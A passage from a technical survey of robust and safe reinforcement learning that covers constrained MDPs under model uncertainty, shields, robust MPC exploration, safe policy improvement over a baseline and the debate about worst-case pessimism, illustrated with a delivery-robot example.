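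$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H^5}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Halving the permitted error multiplies this by 4, and doubling the episode length multiplies it by 32. The algorithm must also be able to sample from any state and action on request in the simulator, which a robot learning in the real world cannot do.

The returned policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ in expectation, and its performance is within $\epsilon$ of the best policy that stays within the limit on every trajectory the adversary can produce. This is a much weaker guarantee than coming within $\epsilon$ of the best policy that stays within the limit on average. In the delivery example, a policy that may never slip has to take the road every time, so the guarantee is for a trip of about 20 minutes, although 17.5 is possible. No policy can keep the inspected machine within the limit on every trajectory, so the guarantee is empty in that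 example. Ganguly and Ghosh chose this comparison because the true optimum is hard to compute when both the agent and the adversary can react to the past.

### Which problems are solvable

The table is current as of April 2026. "Solvable" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for finite states and actions. The goal in every row except the last is a near-optimal stationary policy.

| Setting | Status | Reason |
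| --- | --- | --- |
| Known kernel, any number of safety limits | Solvable | Linear programming |
| (s,a)- or r-rectangular set, no safety limit | Solvable | Dynamic programming; subgradient descent also converges |
| s-rectangular set, no safety limit | Solvable; open for subgradient descent | Dynamic programming works, but nobody has proved that descent always does |
| Contamination set with a suitable fail state, with safety limits | Solvable | One kernel is worst for every cost, so the problem is an ordinary constrained MDP |
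| Two kernels, no safety limit | Open | Descent can get stuck, but the hardness proof needs a longer list |
| Finite list of kernels of any length, no safety limit | Hard | A solution would solve 3-SAT |
| (s,a)-rectangular set, one safety limit | Open | The hardness proof needs many limits, and the known algorithms need extra assumptions |
| (s,a)-rectangular set, any number of safety limits | Hard | Even finding out whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard |
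| (s,a)-rectangular set, one safety limit, policies with memory | Solvable against a weaker standard | RCVI matches the best policy that is safe on every trajectory |

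## What is guaranteed while the agent is still learning

The guarantees for RRPO, RNPG and RCVI apply only to the policy that each algorithm returns. That may be enough if training takes place in a simulator, but a robot that learns on a real footbridge can fall into the river during training, before the guarantees apply.

### Four meanings of "safe"

Safety guarantees differ in which policies they cover and in what they require of each policy. For the delivery robot with its 1% limit, the four combinations are:

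| | In expectation | On every trajectory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Final policy** | After training, each trip has at most a 1% chance of a slip | After training, the robot never slips |
| **Every policy tried** | Each trip has at most a 1% chance of a slip, from the first day of training | The robot never slips, even in training |

Solving the worst-case Lagrangian problem gives the guarantee in the top left cell for every environment in the uncertainty set. A robot that uses the footbridge on 10% of trips stays within its limit in frost, even though it still slips on one frosty trip in a hundred.

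The phrase "zero violation" can refer to several of these cells. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that a primal-dual algorithm returns a near-optimal policy with zero violation after a number of episodes that grows like $|S||A|H^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, where $\zeta$ measures the available slack. This guarantee covers the returned policy, not the episodes spent finding it. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase for the bottom left cell, where the policy in every episode keeps the limit in expectation. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit itself to zero, which puts the requirement in the right-hand column.

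### Why multiplier methods break the limit in training

Dual ascent raises the multiplier only after measuring a violation. If the delivery robot starts with a multiplier of zero and the earlier step size of 1,000, it takes the footbridge in each of the first nine rounds, at four times the permitted slip rate. Starting at 500 only postpones the violations. The robot takes the road for 25 rounds while the multiplier falls to 250, and then the footbridge becomes attractive again.

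Violations also recur later, as they did when the robot jumped between its two routes. *SGPC* (2026) describes similar oscillations in reward and cost near the safety boundary, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes them to the multiplier lagging behind rapid changes in the policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common remedy, which adds terms for the current violation and its rate of change so that the multiplier responds sooner, though still to costs the agent has already incurred.

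Many convergence bounds hide these violations because they let safe rounds cancel unsafe ones. Over 1,000 rounds near the best multiplier, the robot takes the footbridge in about 250, exceeding the limit by 3 percentage points each time, and takes the road in the other 750, staying 1 point below it. The signed total is zero, but if each round is one trip, the footbridge rounds add 7.5 expected slips above the limit, and this excess grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gave the first primal-dual algorithm for which the excess provably grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The average excess per round therefore tends to zero, but any particular episode may still break the limit.

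Even when the multiplier update uses worst-case costs, the intermediate policies can break the worst-case limit. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) say in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that robust Lagrangian methods cannot provably guarantee safety at any time. A designer can keep the agent from acting on intermediate policies by solving the robust problem on a model before each real episode.

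### The argument for worst-case exploration

Let $\mathcal U_k$ be the uncertainty set before episode $k$. The argument that an agent can learn without ever using an unsafe policy has four premises:

1. The true kernel $P^*$ is in the initial set $\mathcal U_0$.
2. The agent knows a policy that keeps the limit for every kernel in $\mathcal U_0$.
3. The algorithm never underestimates the worst-case safety cost, and the agent uses only policies for which this cost is at most $b$.
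4. The set shrinks only when the evidence really rules a kernel out.

Premises 1 and 4 keep $P^*$ in the set throughout, so every policy the agent uses satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_k,P^*)\le\max_{P\in\mathcal U_k}J_1(\pi_k,P)\le b.$$

Shrinking the uncertainty set can't raise a policy's worst-case cost, so the starting policy remains permitted and the agent always has a safe policy to follow. This argument is valid, but each of its premises can be false.

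Data alone cannot establish the first premise. Zanon and Gros (2019) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* that, without further assumptions about the process, no finite sample can guarantee that a bounded set contains every future disturbance. For example, if disturbances are independent draws from one continuous distribution and a designer uses the range of 1,000 past disturbances as the set, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 falls outside it.

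The second premise is that the agent knows a safe policy, not just that one exists. In the earlier corridor example, one corridor is always open, but a robot that doesn't know which one cannot meet the safety limit. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that, given a strictly safe policy, has zero violation throughout learning with high probability. If such a policy exists but the agent doesn't know it, the paper guarantees only that the total violation stays bounded.

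The third premise fails if the agent plans with an average model. For the earlier scalar system, $x_{t+1}=1.5x_t+u_t+w_t$, planning with the average disturbance of zero puts the safe boundary at 2 instead of 1.2. From $x=1.5$, a disturbance that stays at 0.4 then pushes the state past 3 on the fifth step, even if the agent applies full control. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that enforced the limit only on the average model. It violated the limit on both a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart.

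The fourth premise fails if the evidence is unsound. Suppose an agent measures a drift of 0.2 at one spot and assumes that drift changes by at most 0.1 per metre. It then rules out any drift above 0.3 one metre away. If the ground there is icy and the drift is actually 0.7, the agent has removed the true environment from its set. Repeated testing can also make the premise fail, though less obviously. If the agent recalculates a 95% confidence set after every episode, each new set might exclude the true environment, so the overall confidence can be far below 95%. One solution is to allow the $n$th update a failure probability of only $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$ over infinitely many updates, and Vignola and colleagues use them for a version of their method that redraws its models in every episode.

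### Random exploration inside a robust plan

Zanon and Gros aim for the strictest guarantee in the table, with no violation on any trajectory, even while exploring. They use model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, applies the first action of the plan and then plans again. Their model is linear with an added disturbance $w$ from a bounded set $W$. Each plan handles the disturbance as follows:

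1. The controller predicts the future states as if $w$ were zero.
2. It tightens the limits at each future step by the largest error that disturbances could have caused by then, assuming that a simple feedback rule corrects part of the error.
3. It requires the plan to end well inside a robust invariant set, in which the feedback rule alone can keep the system safe forever.

If such a plan exists now, another will exist at the next step, whatever disturbance in $W$ occurs.

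An action is safe if it can be the first step of such a plan. The controller can test an action by fixing it as the first step and checking whether the planning problem still has a solution. It therefore never has to write out the full set of safe actions, which would be difficult for most systems.

In the scalar system, suppose the feedback rule applies $-1.5$ times the current error. This cancels each error in one step and reserves 0.6 of the control for corrections. At $x=0.6$, ten-step plans exist for first controls between $-1$ and about $-0.11$, which is close to the exact safe range of $-1$ to $-0.1$. With five-step plans, the upper end is about $-0.21$ because the plan has less time to reach the final set.

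To explore, the controller draws a random action $q$ and adds a penalty $\rho\|u_0-q\|$ to the cost of the plan, where $u_0$ is the plan's first action. The constraints stay the same. If $\rho$ is large, the result is the safe action nearest to $q$. At $x=0.6$, a draw of $-0.5$ stays unchanged, while a draw of $0.5$ becomes $-0.11$, the edge of the safe set. If the draws are uniform between $-1$ and 1, about 56% of them become $-0.11$. Zanon and Gros warn that constrained exploration can bias the gradient estimates of some learning algorithms.

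Learning may also change the cost function, the feedback rule and the shape of $W$, as long as $W$ contains every disturbance observed so far. In one simulation, $W$ had four sides and the true set was an octagon. The algorithm fitted $W$ closely on the side that limited the current task and more loosely elsewhere.

Zanon and Gros's theorem bounds the probability of ever violating a constraint by $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the probability, given the data, that the model's set contains every possible disturbance. They concede that $\eta$ is difficult to compute in general, so the theorem doesn't give a numerical bound. The learning rule also makes the fourth premise harder to justify. If $W$ starts out wide, the algorithm may shrink it towards the observed samples and exclude strong gusts that haven't occurred yet but still could.

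When a disturbance falls outside $W$, the controller immediately enlarges the set. This tightens the limits and may leave no valid plan, so the controller allows plans that exceed the state limits at a high penalty. This keeps it running, but Zanon and Gros acknowledge that safety may be lost until it recovers.

### Shields that learn from data

A shield is a program that stands between the agent and the environment and blocks unsafe choices. Most shields require known transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build one from samples:

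1. **Learn intervals.** For each state, action and next state, they count the observed transitions and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a probability. The uncertainty set contains every kernel that fits all the intervals.
2. **Find the lowest achievable risk.** Let $\beta(s)$ be the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state from $s$, if the agent acts as safely as possible and the adversary picks the worst kernel. It equals 1 in forbidden states, and elsewhere
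$$\beta(s)=\min_a\max_{P\in\mathcal U}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta(s').$$
3. **Spend a budget.** Each episode starts with a violation budget $p$, the highest acceptable probability of failure. With each action, the agent assigns a budget $v(s')$ to every possible next state, which must be at least $\beta(s')$. The shield allows the choice only if the worst-case expected value of the next budget is no more than the current one.

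Suppose $p=10\%$ and the worst-case slip rate on each of several bridges is 5%. If the robot crosses the first bridge without slipping, its remaining budget is about 5.3%, since $0.05\times1+0.95\times0.053\approx0.10$. This is enough for a second bridge, and another safe crossing leaves about 0.28%. The robot may then cross a third bridge with a probability of at most 5.5%, and must otherwise take a safe route.

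The shield guarantees that the probability of breaking the rule at any time in an episode is at most $p$, however long the episode lasts. This holds for every policy the agent tries, including the first random ones. But the bound applies to each episode separately, so with $p=1\%$, a training run of 10,000 episodes may include about 100 failures.

The certificate also depends on the intervals, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues set to an overall confidence of 95% in their tests. This leaves a 5% risk, separate from $p$, that the intervals miss the true kernel. If they do, the failure probability may exceed $p$ in every episode.

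If $\beta$ is exact, the shield permits every policy that is safe for the whole uncertainty set, including random mixtures. For example, after 40 slips in 1,000 footbridge crossings, the upper end of the 95% interval for the slip rate is about 5.4%. Under a 1% limit, the shield would therefore let the delivery robot use the footbridge on up to 18% of trips.

Ruling out a transition that never occurred in the data requires an extra assumption, because no number of samples can prove it impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has probability at least $p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is known. If all samples for an action lead to the same state, ruling out any other outcome at 95% confidence takes about 370 samples when $p_{\min}=1\%$, and about 3,700 when $p_{\min}=0.1\%$.

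In their experiments, the samples come from a simulator that allows every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so the guarantee starts only after the data has been collected. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead learns the model while the agent explores.

### Safety on a sample of models

Intervals for every transition are impractical when states are continuous. Vignola and colleagues instead model the unknown dynamics with a Gaussian process, which gives a best estimate of a function and an error bar at every point. They sample $M$ models from it and require each policy to satisfy a slightly tightened limit under all of them. As data arrive, they clip the models to the range the error bars still allow.

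The method works if at least one of the models is within a small distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. Nobody needs to know which one, because the policy has to be safe on all of them. This happens with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log\!\left(1-e^{-n\left(B^2/2+\varphi(\zeta)\right)}\right)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of state variables, $B$ bounds how far the true dynamics can differ from the initial estimate, and $\varphi(\zeta)$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. For $\delta=0.05$, $B=2$ and $\varphi(\zeta)=3$, a system with one state variable requires 444 models, and a system with four requires about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the theorem no longer applies in that case.

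The safety limit must also be tightened considerably. For episodes of $T$ steps with $n$ state variables, a safety cost of at most $C$ per step and noise of size $\sigma$, the tightening is $\zeta\sqrt n\,T^2C/\sigma$. With $T=100$, $C=1$, $\sigma=0.1$ and one state variable, even $\zeta=0.00001$ lowers the limit by 1.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the policy's expected safety cost stays within the limit in every episode. Vignola and colleagues state that individual trajectories may exceed the limit. A shield with budget $p$ limits how often an episode contains any violation, whereas this method limits the average total cost. It can therefore allow a rare episode with a very high safety cost.

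### When caution prevents learning

An agent that stays in the region where it is certain to be safe collects data only from that region. If the region is small, the data may never justify enlarging it.

A limit in expectation lets the agent explore while staying within the limit. The delivery robot has a road that is known to be safe, so it can send 1% of its trips over an untested bridge even under the assumption that every crossing might fail. After 4 slips in 100 crossings, a 95% interval puts the slip rate below 10%, so the robot can use the bridge on 10% of trips. This process is slow, since the first 100 crossings take about 10,000 trips.

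Kitamura and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. The agent uses its known safe policy whenever it is too uncertain about that policy's safety cost. Otherwise, among the policies that are safe by a pessimistic estimate, it picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. Early in training, there may be no policy that passes the pessimistic test. Once the agent is certain enough about the safe policy's cost, some policies do pass, namely mixtures of the safe policy with a little of the unknown best policy. The number of episodes in which the agent has to use the safe policy grows only logarithmically with the length of training, but it roughly quadruples when the safe policy's margin is halved.

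Mixing doesn't help if the agent must be safe on every trajectory. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) proves that the largest region that is safe under the current model can grow only if the agent learns something about states or actions outside that region. Since all its data come from inside the region, the agent has to extrapolate, for example by assuming a limit on how fast the dynamics can change from one point to the next.

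In a variant of the scalar system, a fixed drift that depends only on position replaces the random disturbance. The drift is zero everywhere, but the agent knows only that it is at most 0.4. The agent starts with the region up to 1.2, explores all of it and finds no drift. Without further assumptions, it must still allow for a drift of 0.4 just beyond 1.2, so the region never grows, although the true safe region extends to 2. If the agent also knows that the drift changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, it can extend the boundary to 1.6, explore again, and continue to 1.8, 1.9 and so on towards 2.

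Yang and colleagues' algorithm alternates between finding the largest safe region under the current model and removing every transition that the new data and the smoothness assumption exclude. They prove that the region never shrinks and that the process stops only when neither step can make progress. Their setting is deterministic, and the agent may start an episode in any state. Exact removal is NP-hard, so in practice the algorithm removes only transitions that pass a simpler test. This is still safe, but leaves the model more uncertain than necessary.

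The region may stop growing well short of the true safe region. Suppose the scalar system's region can grow only in steps of 0.1. If the drift may change by 1 per unit of distance, growth stops at 1.8. If it may change by 4, the region never grows beyond 1.2. If the agent initially has to allow for a drift of 0.7, it has no safe region and can't take any measurements. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues had a similar problem in a slippery version of the game Pacman, where small samples left the intervals too wide for any shield to meet the required safety level. They could draw more samples from the simulator, but a robot without a simulator can't.

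An agent may also lack an incentive to explore even when it is allowed to, because the policy that looks best visits only familiar states and actions. Vignola and colleagues therefore add a second constraint, which requires each policy to visit states and actions where the model is uncertain enough. The constraint has no effect when the policy with the best expected reward already meets it. When no safe policy can meet it, the agent can learn little more safely, so it stops exploring. Vignola and colleagues prove that exploration stops after finitely many episodes, and that the final policy is nearly as good as the best one the agent could have reached through a continuous series of safe changes.

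The restriction to reachable policies matters when the safe options are disconnected. A robot that starts in one room may never learn that the next room is safe if the only passage between them might be too narrow. Yang and colleagues note that exploring such a region requires starting again from inside it.

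## How much performance is lost

Every protection described so far prevents the agent from taking some options that would have been harmless in the true environment. A policy's performance loss is its extra cost compared with the best policy for the true kernel $P^*$. When there is a safety limit, the comparison is with the best policy that satisfies it under $P^*$.

### Where the loss comes from

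Suppose the delivery robot can also use a tunnel, which has no slips and takes 18 minutes when clear and 30 when congested. Today is dry and the tunnel is clear, but the robot doesn't know this. Each row of the table adds one source of loss to the rows above it:

| Source of loss | Resulting policy | Average trip today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Footbridge 25%, tunnel 75% | 16.0 min |
| Keeping the 1% slip limit even in frost | Footbridge 10%, tunnel 90% | 17.2 min |
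| Guarding the travel time against congestion | Footbridge 10%, road 90% | 19.0 min |
| Avoiding a safe yard on the road that nobody has certified, which makes the road trip 22 minutes | Footbridge 10%, longer road 90% | 20.8 min |
| Stopping the training early | Footbridge 8%, longer road 92% | 21.0 min |

Guarding the constraint accounts for 1.2 minutes of the 5-minute loss, guarding the objective (travel time) for 1.8, the small region for 1.8 and the algorithm for 0.2. The split depends on the order of the rows. If the robot guarded travel time first, the first two losses would be 1.5 minutes each. The loss from the algorithm can be negative, because a policy that ends up slightly over the limit is usually faster.

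More data removes the first two losses only if the uncertainty comes from a lack of data. The Weissman radius then shrinks as samples accumulate, and both losses vanish with it, though for the constraint this also requires some slack in the true environment. But if the robot needs one policy for both frosty and dry days, the losses remain however much data it collects. Similarly, a region that is small because of an unknown drift can grow as the agent measures the drift, but a random disturbance, or a verifier that can't certify any more states, limits the region permanently. Algorithmic error mostly shrinks with computation, although RRPO's error term shrinks only with the uncertainty set.

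### The cost of trusting the simulator

Chow and colleagues work out the loss for a simpler definition of safety, in which a new policy is safe if its true cost is no higher than that of a baseline policy $\pi_B$, such as the one a company uses now. The designer knows the baseline's true cost. In the notation of a constrained MDP, the safety cost is the objective itself, so $J_1=J_0$, and the limit $b$ is the baseline's cost. This definition protects the company from an update that raises the cost, but a robot could still match its old delivery times while slipping more often, unless the cost includes slips.

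The one-step costs lie between $-R$ and $R$, and the simulator's kernel $\hat P$ differs from $P^*$ by at most $e(s,a)$ in the L1 norm. The obvious method is to trust the simulator and use its optimal policy, $\pi_S$. The bound on its loss $\Phi(\pi_S)$ takes three steps:

1. No total future cost is larger than $R/(1-\gamma)$ in size, so one faulty transition changes the expected cost by at most $\gamma R\,e(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$.
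2. The discounted number of transitions in an episode is $1/(1-\gamma)$. The simulator therefore misjudges any policy by at most $\gamma R/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest error.
3. The simulator may make $\pi_S$ look too cheap and the truly best policy look too expensive, which doubles the bound:

$$\Phi(\pi_S)\le\frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}e(s,a).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=1$, the factor is 180. The earlier example with 10 states, 4 actions and 1,000 samples per state-action pair had an error of 0.165, which gives a bound of 29.7. Total costs range from $-10$ to 10, so no policy can lose more than 20 and this bound is uninformative. With 100 times as many samples, the error falls to 0.0165 and the bound to 2.97, about 15% of the range.

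In general, the bound is informative only if the largest error is below $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. In the example, this requires about 2,200 samples per pair at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 267,000 at $\gamma=0.99$.

The bound uses the simulator's largest error anywhere because optimisation favours whatever scores well in the simulator, including places where the simulator is wrong. For the same reason, $\pi_S$ may be worse than the baseline.

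### Charging for uncertainty

The first safe method of Chow and colleagues adds a surcharge to the cost wherever the simulator is unreliable:

$$\hat c(s,a)=c_0(s,a)+\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,e(s,a).$$

The extra cost added in the simulator covers the most that a transition error could add, so a policy's adjusted cost is never below its true cost. The designer solves the adjusted problem as an ordinary MDP and replaces the baseline with the resulting policy only if that policy's adjusted cost is below the baseline's true cost.

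The second method solves a robust MDP over all kernels within $e$ of $\hat P$ and applies the same test to the worst-case cost. Chow and colleagues give the same bound for both methods:

$$\Phi(\pi)\le\min\Big\{\frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_{s,a}d^*(s,a)\,e(s,a),\;\Phi(\pi_B)\Big\}.$$

Here $d^*$ is the occupancy measure of the best policy in the true environment. The second term applies because neither method ever does worse than the baseline. The first term counts errors only in states the best policy visits, because a cautious method never steers the policy toward badly modelled states. If the best policy spends 95% of its discounted time where the error is 0.0165 and 5% where it is 0.165, the first term is 4.3, while the bound for trusting the simulator is still 29.7.

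The proof is sound for the robust method but not for the surcharge, because it assumes that total costs stay within $R/(1-\gamma)$ and surcharges can push them far beyond that. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the simulator gives the best policy a 0.5% chance of entering, on its first move, a completely unknown state that it never enters in reality. The adjusted cost from that state can reach 190, which makes the best policy look about 1 worse than it is. The method may then choose a policy that is almost 1 worse, while the stated bound allows a loss of only 0.18. Measuring the frequencies in the simulator instead of the true environment fixes the bound.

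Even where the two bounds agree, the robust method accepts more policies. The surcharge is calculated as if every error moved probability from the best conceivable future to the worst, whereas the robust method considers only futures that are actually possible. Suppose the error is 0.0165 everywhere and a new policy's simulated cost is 1 lower than the baseline's. The surcharges add 1.485 in total, so the surcharge method rejects the policy. If the possible next states never differ by more than 2 in worst-case future cost, the worst kernel adds at most 0.15, so the robust method accepts it. Chow and colleagues prove that a policy's worst-case cost never exceeds its adjusted cost, so the robust method finds a replacement for the baseline whenever the surcharge method does. The robust method needs more computation, which grows roughly with the cube of the number of states instead of the square.

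### The augmented robust problem

The robust method minimises the worst-case cost even when the baseline's cost leaves room to spare. The third method uses that room. It minimises the cost in the simulator, subject to a worst-case guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\min_\pi\;\max_{P\in\mathcal U}\;\big[J_0(\pi,\hat P)+\lambda\,(J_0(\pi,P)-b)\big].$$

(In the paper's reward form, this is a minimum over multipliers, a maximum over policies and a minimum over kernels.)

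Suppose the simulator predicts that the footbridge route takes 10 minutes, but it could take 30 if the bridge is icy. The road always takes 20 minutes, and the baseline is a 22-minute detour. The robust method takes the road on every trip. The augmented problem allows the footbridge on 20% of trips, so the average trip takes 18 minutes if the simulator is right and 22 if the bridge is icy.

Chow and colleagues combine both costs in one MDP by pairing two copies of the state. Copy $x$ follows the uncertain kernel $P$, copy $y$ follows the simulator, and the cost of each step is $\lambda c_0(x,a)+c_0(y,a)$. The policy takes both copies as input, so an operator must run the simulator alongside the real system.

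Pairing two copies of the environment changes the problem, because the agent must apply the same action $a$ to both. Suppose each copy starts in a left or right room at random, and the correct action depends on the room. An agent in one environment can always choose correctly. With two copies, the rooms differ half the time, and the shared action is then wrong for one of them. The paired problem therefore overstates the performance loss even if the simulator is perfect.

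The safety theorem says that if the problem has a saddle point, its policy is safe, and that the method otherwise returns the baseline. For a true saddle point $(\pi_0,\lambda^*)$ this is correct. Raising $\lambda$ above $\lambda^*$ can't increase the Lagrangian of $\pi_0$, so its worst-case cost can't exceed $b$. The published argument takes another route and has several weak steps:

- **Swapping the policy and the kernel.** The paper cites a theorem for rectangular sets. But $P(\cdot\mid x,a)$ must be the same for every $y$, so the set isn't rectangular over pairs. The algorithm in fact lets the adversary choose again for each pair. The swap is valid for that larger set, at the price of more pessimism.
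- **Comparing with the true environment.** The inequality between the robust value and the true dual value is printed the wrong way round. Once corrected, it shows that some safe policy exists, which the baseline already proves.
- **Swapping the multiplier and the policy.** The paper finds the best multiplier $\lambda^*$ and takes any policy that is optimal for it as the other half of a saddle point. In the footbridge example, $\lambda^*=1$, and "always footbridge" and "always road" both have a Lagrangian of 18. The algorithm could return "always footbridge", with a worst case of 30 minutes against the baseline's 22.

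Later results weaken the third step further. A saddle point requires a zero duality gap, and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* gives a counterexample showing that the gap can be nonzero in a robust constrained problem. The gap can remain even when the objective uses a single trusted kernel. If the inspected machine's designer assumes $q=0.5$ when computing the bill but still guarantees 0.1 inspections for every $q$, the optimum among stationary policies is 0.190 and the dual value is 0.180. The second copy gives the policy a little more memory, but it doesn't record how much of the allowance remains, and Chow and colleagues don't prove that it closes the gap. The mixed policies of Zhang and colleagues would close it, under their definition of worst-case cost.

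The designer can restore safety in every case by computing the policy's worst-case cost before installing it and keeping the baseline if that cost exceeds $b$.

The paper claims the same loss bound as for the robust method, but the bound does not hold. Its proof sets the weight of the simulator term to zero, which turns the problem back into the robust one. If the footbridge is icy, the best policy always takes the road, where the model has no error, so the claimed bound is zero. But the augmented policy still takes the footbridge on 20% of trips and loses 2 minutes, the same as the baseline. The only part of the bound that holds is therefore the baseline's own loss.

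### Comparing both policies in the same environment

All three methods compare a pessimistic estimate of the new policy with a fixed figure for the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example where this comparison fails. The baseline's cost is either $-10$ or $10$, depending on an uncertain event. A new policy faces the same event but reduces its cost by 1 beforehand, so its cost is $-11$ or $9$. The new policy is better in both cases, but a test that compares its worst cost, $9$, with the baseline's best, $-10$, rejects it.

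The remedy is to evaluate both policies under the same kernel:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{P\in\mathcal U}\;\big[J_0(\pi,P)-J_0(\pi_B,P)\big].$$

Minimising regret to the baseline always gives a safe solution, because the baseline itself scores zero and the optimal value is therefore never positive. The designer doesn't need to know the baseline's true cost. The earlier methods must accept or reject a new policy as a whole, but this one can combine it with the baseline. For example, if half of a robot's trips start in a well-surveyed district and half in an unsurveyed one, the robot can use new routes in the first district and the old ones in the second.

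The loss bound has an extra term for errors in the states the baseline visits, but the bound still never exceeds the baseline's loss. Randomising may also be necessary, as it was in the corridor example. If one action saves 1 under the first kernel and nothing under the second, and another action does the reverse, neither guarantees an improvement alone, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected improvement of 0.5.

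The main drawback is computational. The worst kernel must now be bad for the new policy and good for the baseline, and Petrik and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard even for a fixed policy and an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set. Their practical algorithm assumes that the simulator is exact for every action the baseline would take, which reduces the problem to an ordinary robust MDP. This assumption is reasonable in states where the baseline produced the data. But a new policy may enter a state that the baseline never visits, where the algorithm still assumes the simulator is exact for the baseline's action without any data to support it.

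A rule called SPIBB avoids that problem by deviating from the baseline only where there are enough samples. As *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes it, the policy keeps the baseline's probability for every poorly sampled action and puts the remaining probability on the best well-sampled action. This guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy performs at most $\zeta$ worse than the baseline. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends such guarantees to agents that learn online with neural networks. It uses the current policy as the baseline and requires each update to stay close to it.

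*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a separate protection against unsafe states, which a baseline guarantee lacks. The method builds a shield from the same fixed dataset and applies it to each improvement step. In the paper's tests, this improved both average and worst-case performance, most of all when data were scarce. At least in those problems, restricting the agent to safe actions reduced the loss, presumably because it also kept the agent away from actions that only looked good in a small sample.

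### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Critics of worst-case design object that it gives up performance to protect against environments that are unlikely or impossible. They also object that it judges each option by its worst outcome, without considering how well the alternatives would do in the same environment. Suppose route A takes 10 minutes in clear weather and 60 in a storm, while route B takes 30 and 59. Worst-case design picks B, which saves one minute in a storm but loses 20 on every clear day. Minimax regret instead measures how much slower each route is than the best one for the same weather, and picks the route with the smallest maximum gap. The maximum gap is 1 minute for A and 20 for B, so minimax regret picks A.

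*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) applies this criterion when the environment becomes known shortly before deployment. Its method prepares $k$ policies in advance and picks the best one once the environment is known. Finding these policies is NP-hard even for $k=1$, but across the paper's benchmarks, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most. The delivery robot's thermometer had a similar effect, since using a separate policy on frosty days cut its mild-day trips from 23.5 minutes to 21.25.

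However, low regret is a poor substitute for meeting the limit, because a policy can have nearly the lowest achievable slip rate in every environment and still exceed 1% in some of them.

Another way to reduce pessimism is to keep the worst-case objective but shrink the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément discusses "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which limit the number of states where the transition kernel can differ from its nominal value. He also shows that when costs depend only on the current state and action, a set in which states share factors gives the same robust Bellman equation as the larger (s,a)-rectangular set that lets the adversary choose the factors separately for each state and action. Sharing factors therefore doesn't lower the worst-case cost by itself, although pooling data from many states may justify a smaller set for each factor. If costs also depend on the next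 state, sharing factors does matter, but evaluating a policy is then NP-hard even with a single factor.

The dispute is especially active in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't test its beliefs. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) avoids deliberate pessimism and shows that several cautious methods implicitly solve robust MDPs. Some of these methods place all the uncertainty in the rewards and none in the transitions, so their caution may not match the agent's actual uncertainty. By contrast, *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) argues that optimising for a single learned model implicitly assumes that the model is accurate. It instead optimises against unfavourable but plausible transitions.

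Defenders of worst-case methods reply that an average gives little weight to rare harms. If frost occurs on 1% of days, a robot that plans for the average slip rate uses the footbridge on 24.6% of trips, barely less than the 25% a designer would choose without accounting for frost.

*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) measures the loss from planning only for the reference model in three small examples. The planner's worst-case average reward fell short of the best achievable by 2, 0.925 and 0.3 per step. In two of the examples, it chose the risky controller no matter how long it ran. These figures are calculated under the worst kernel, so the comparison inherently favours a robust planner. They show how much reward is lost if the worst case occurs, but not how often it occurs.

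Much of the disagreement goes away if the designer treats the objective and the limit separately. In the table at the start of this section, planning for the worst-case travel time added 1.8 minutes to the robot's trip and prevented no slips. A designer who cares about the worst case only for safety can optimise the objective in the nominal environment and apply the worst case only to the limit. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) makes a similar division for agents with corrupted observations. It optimises ordinary performance subject to a floor on worst-case performance, and replaces the fixed penalty weight of earlier methods with a learned multiplier.

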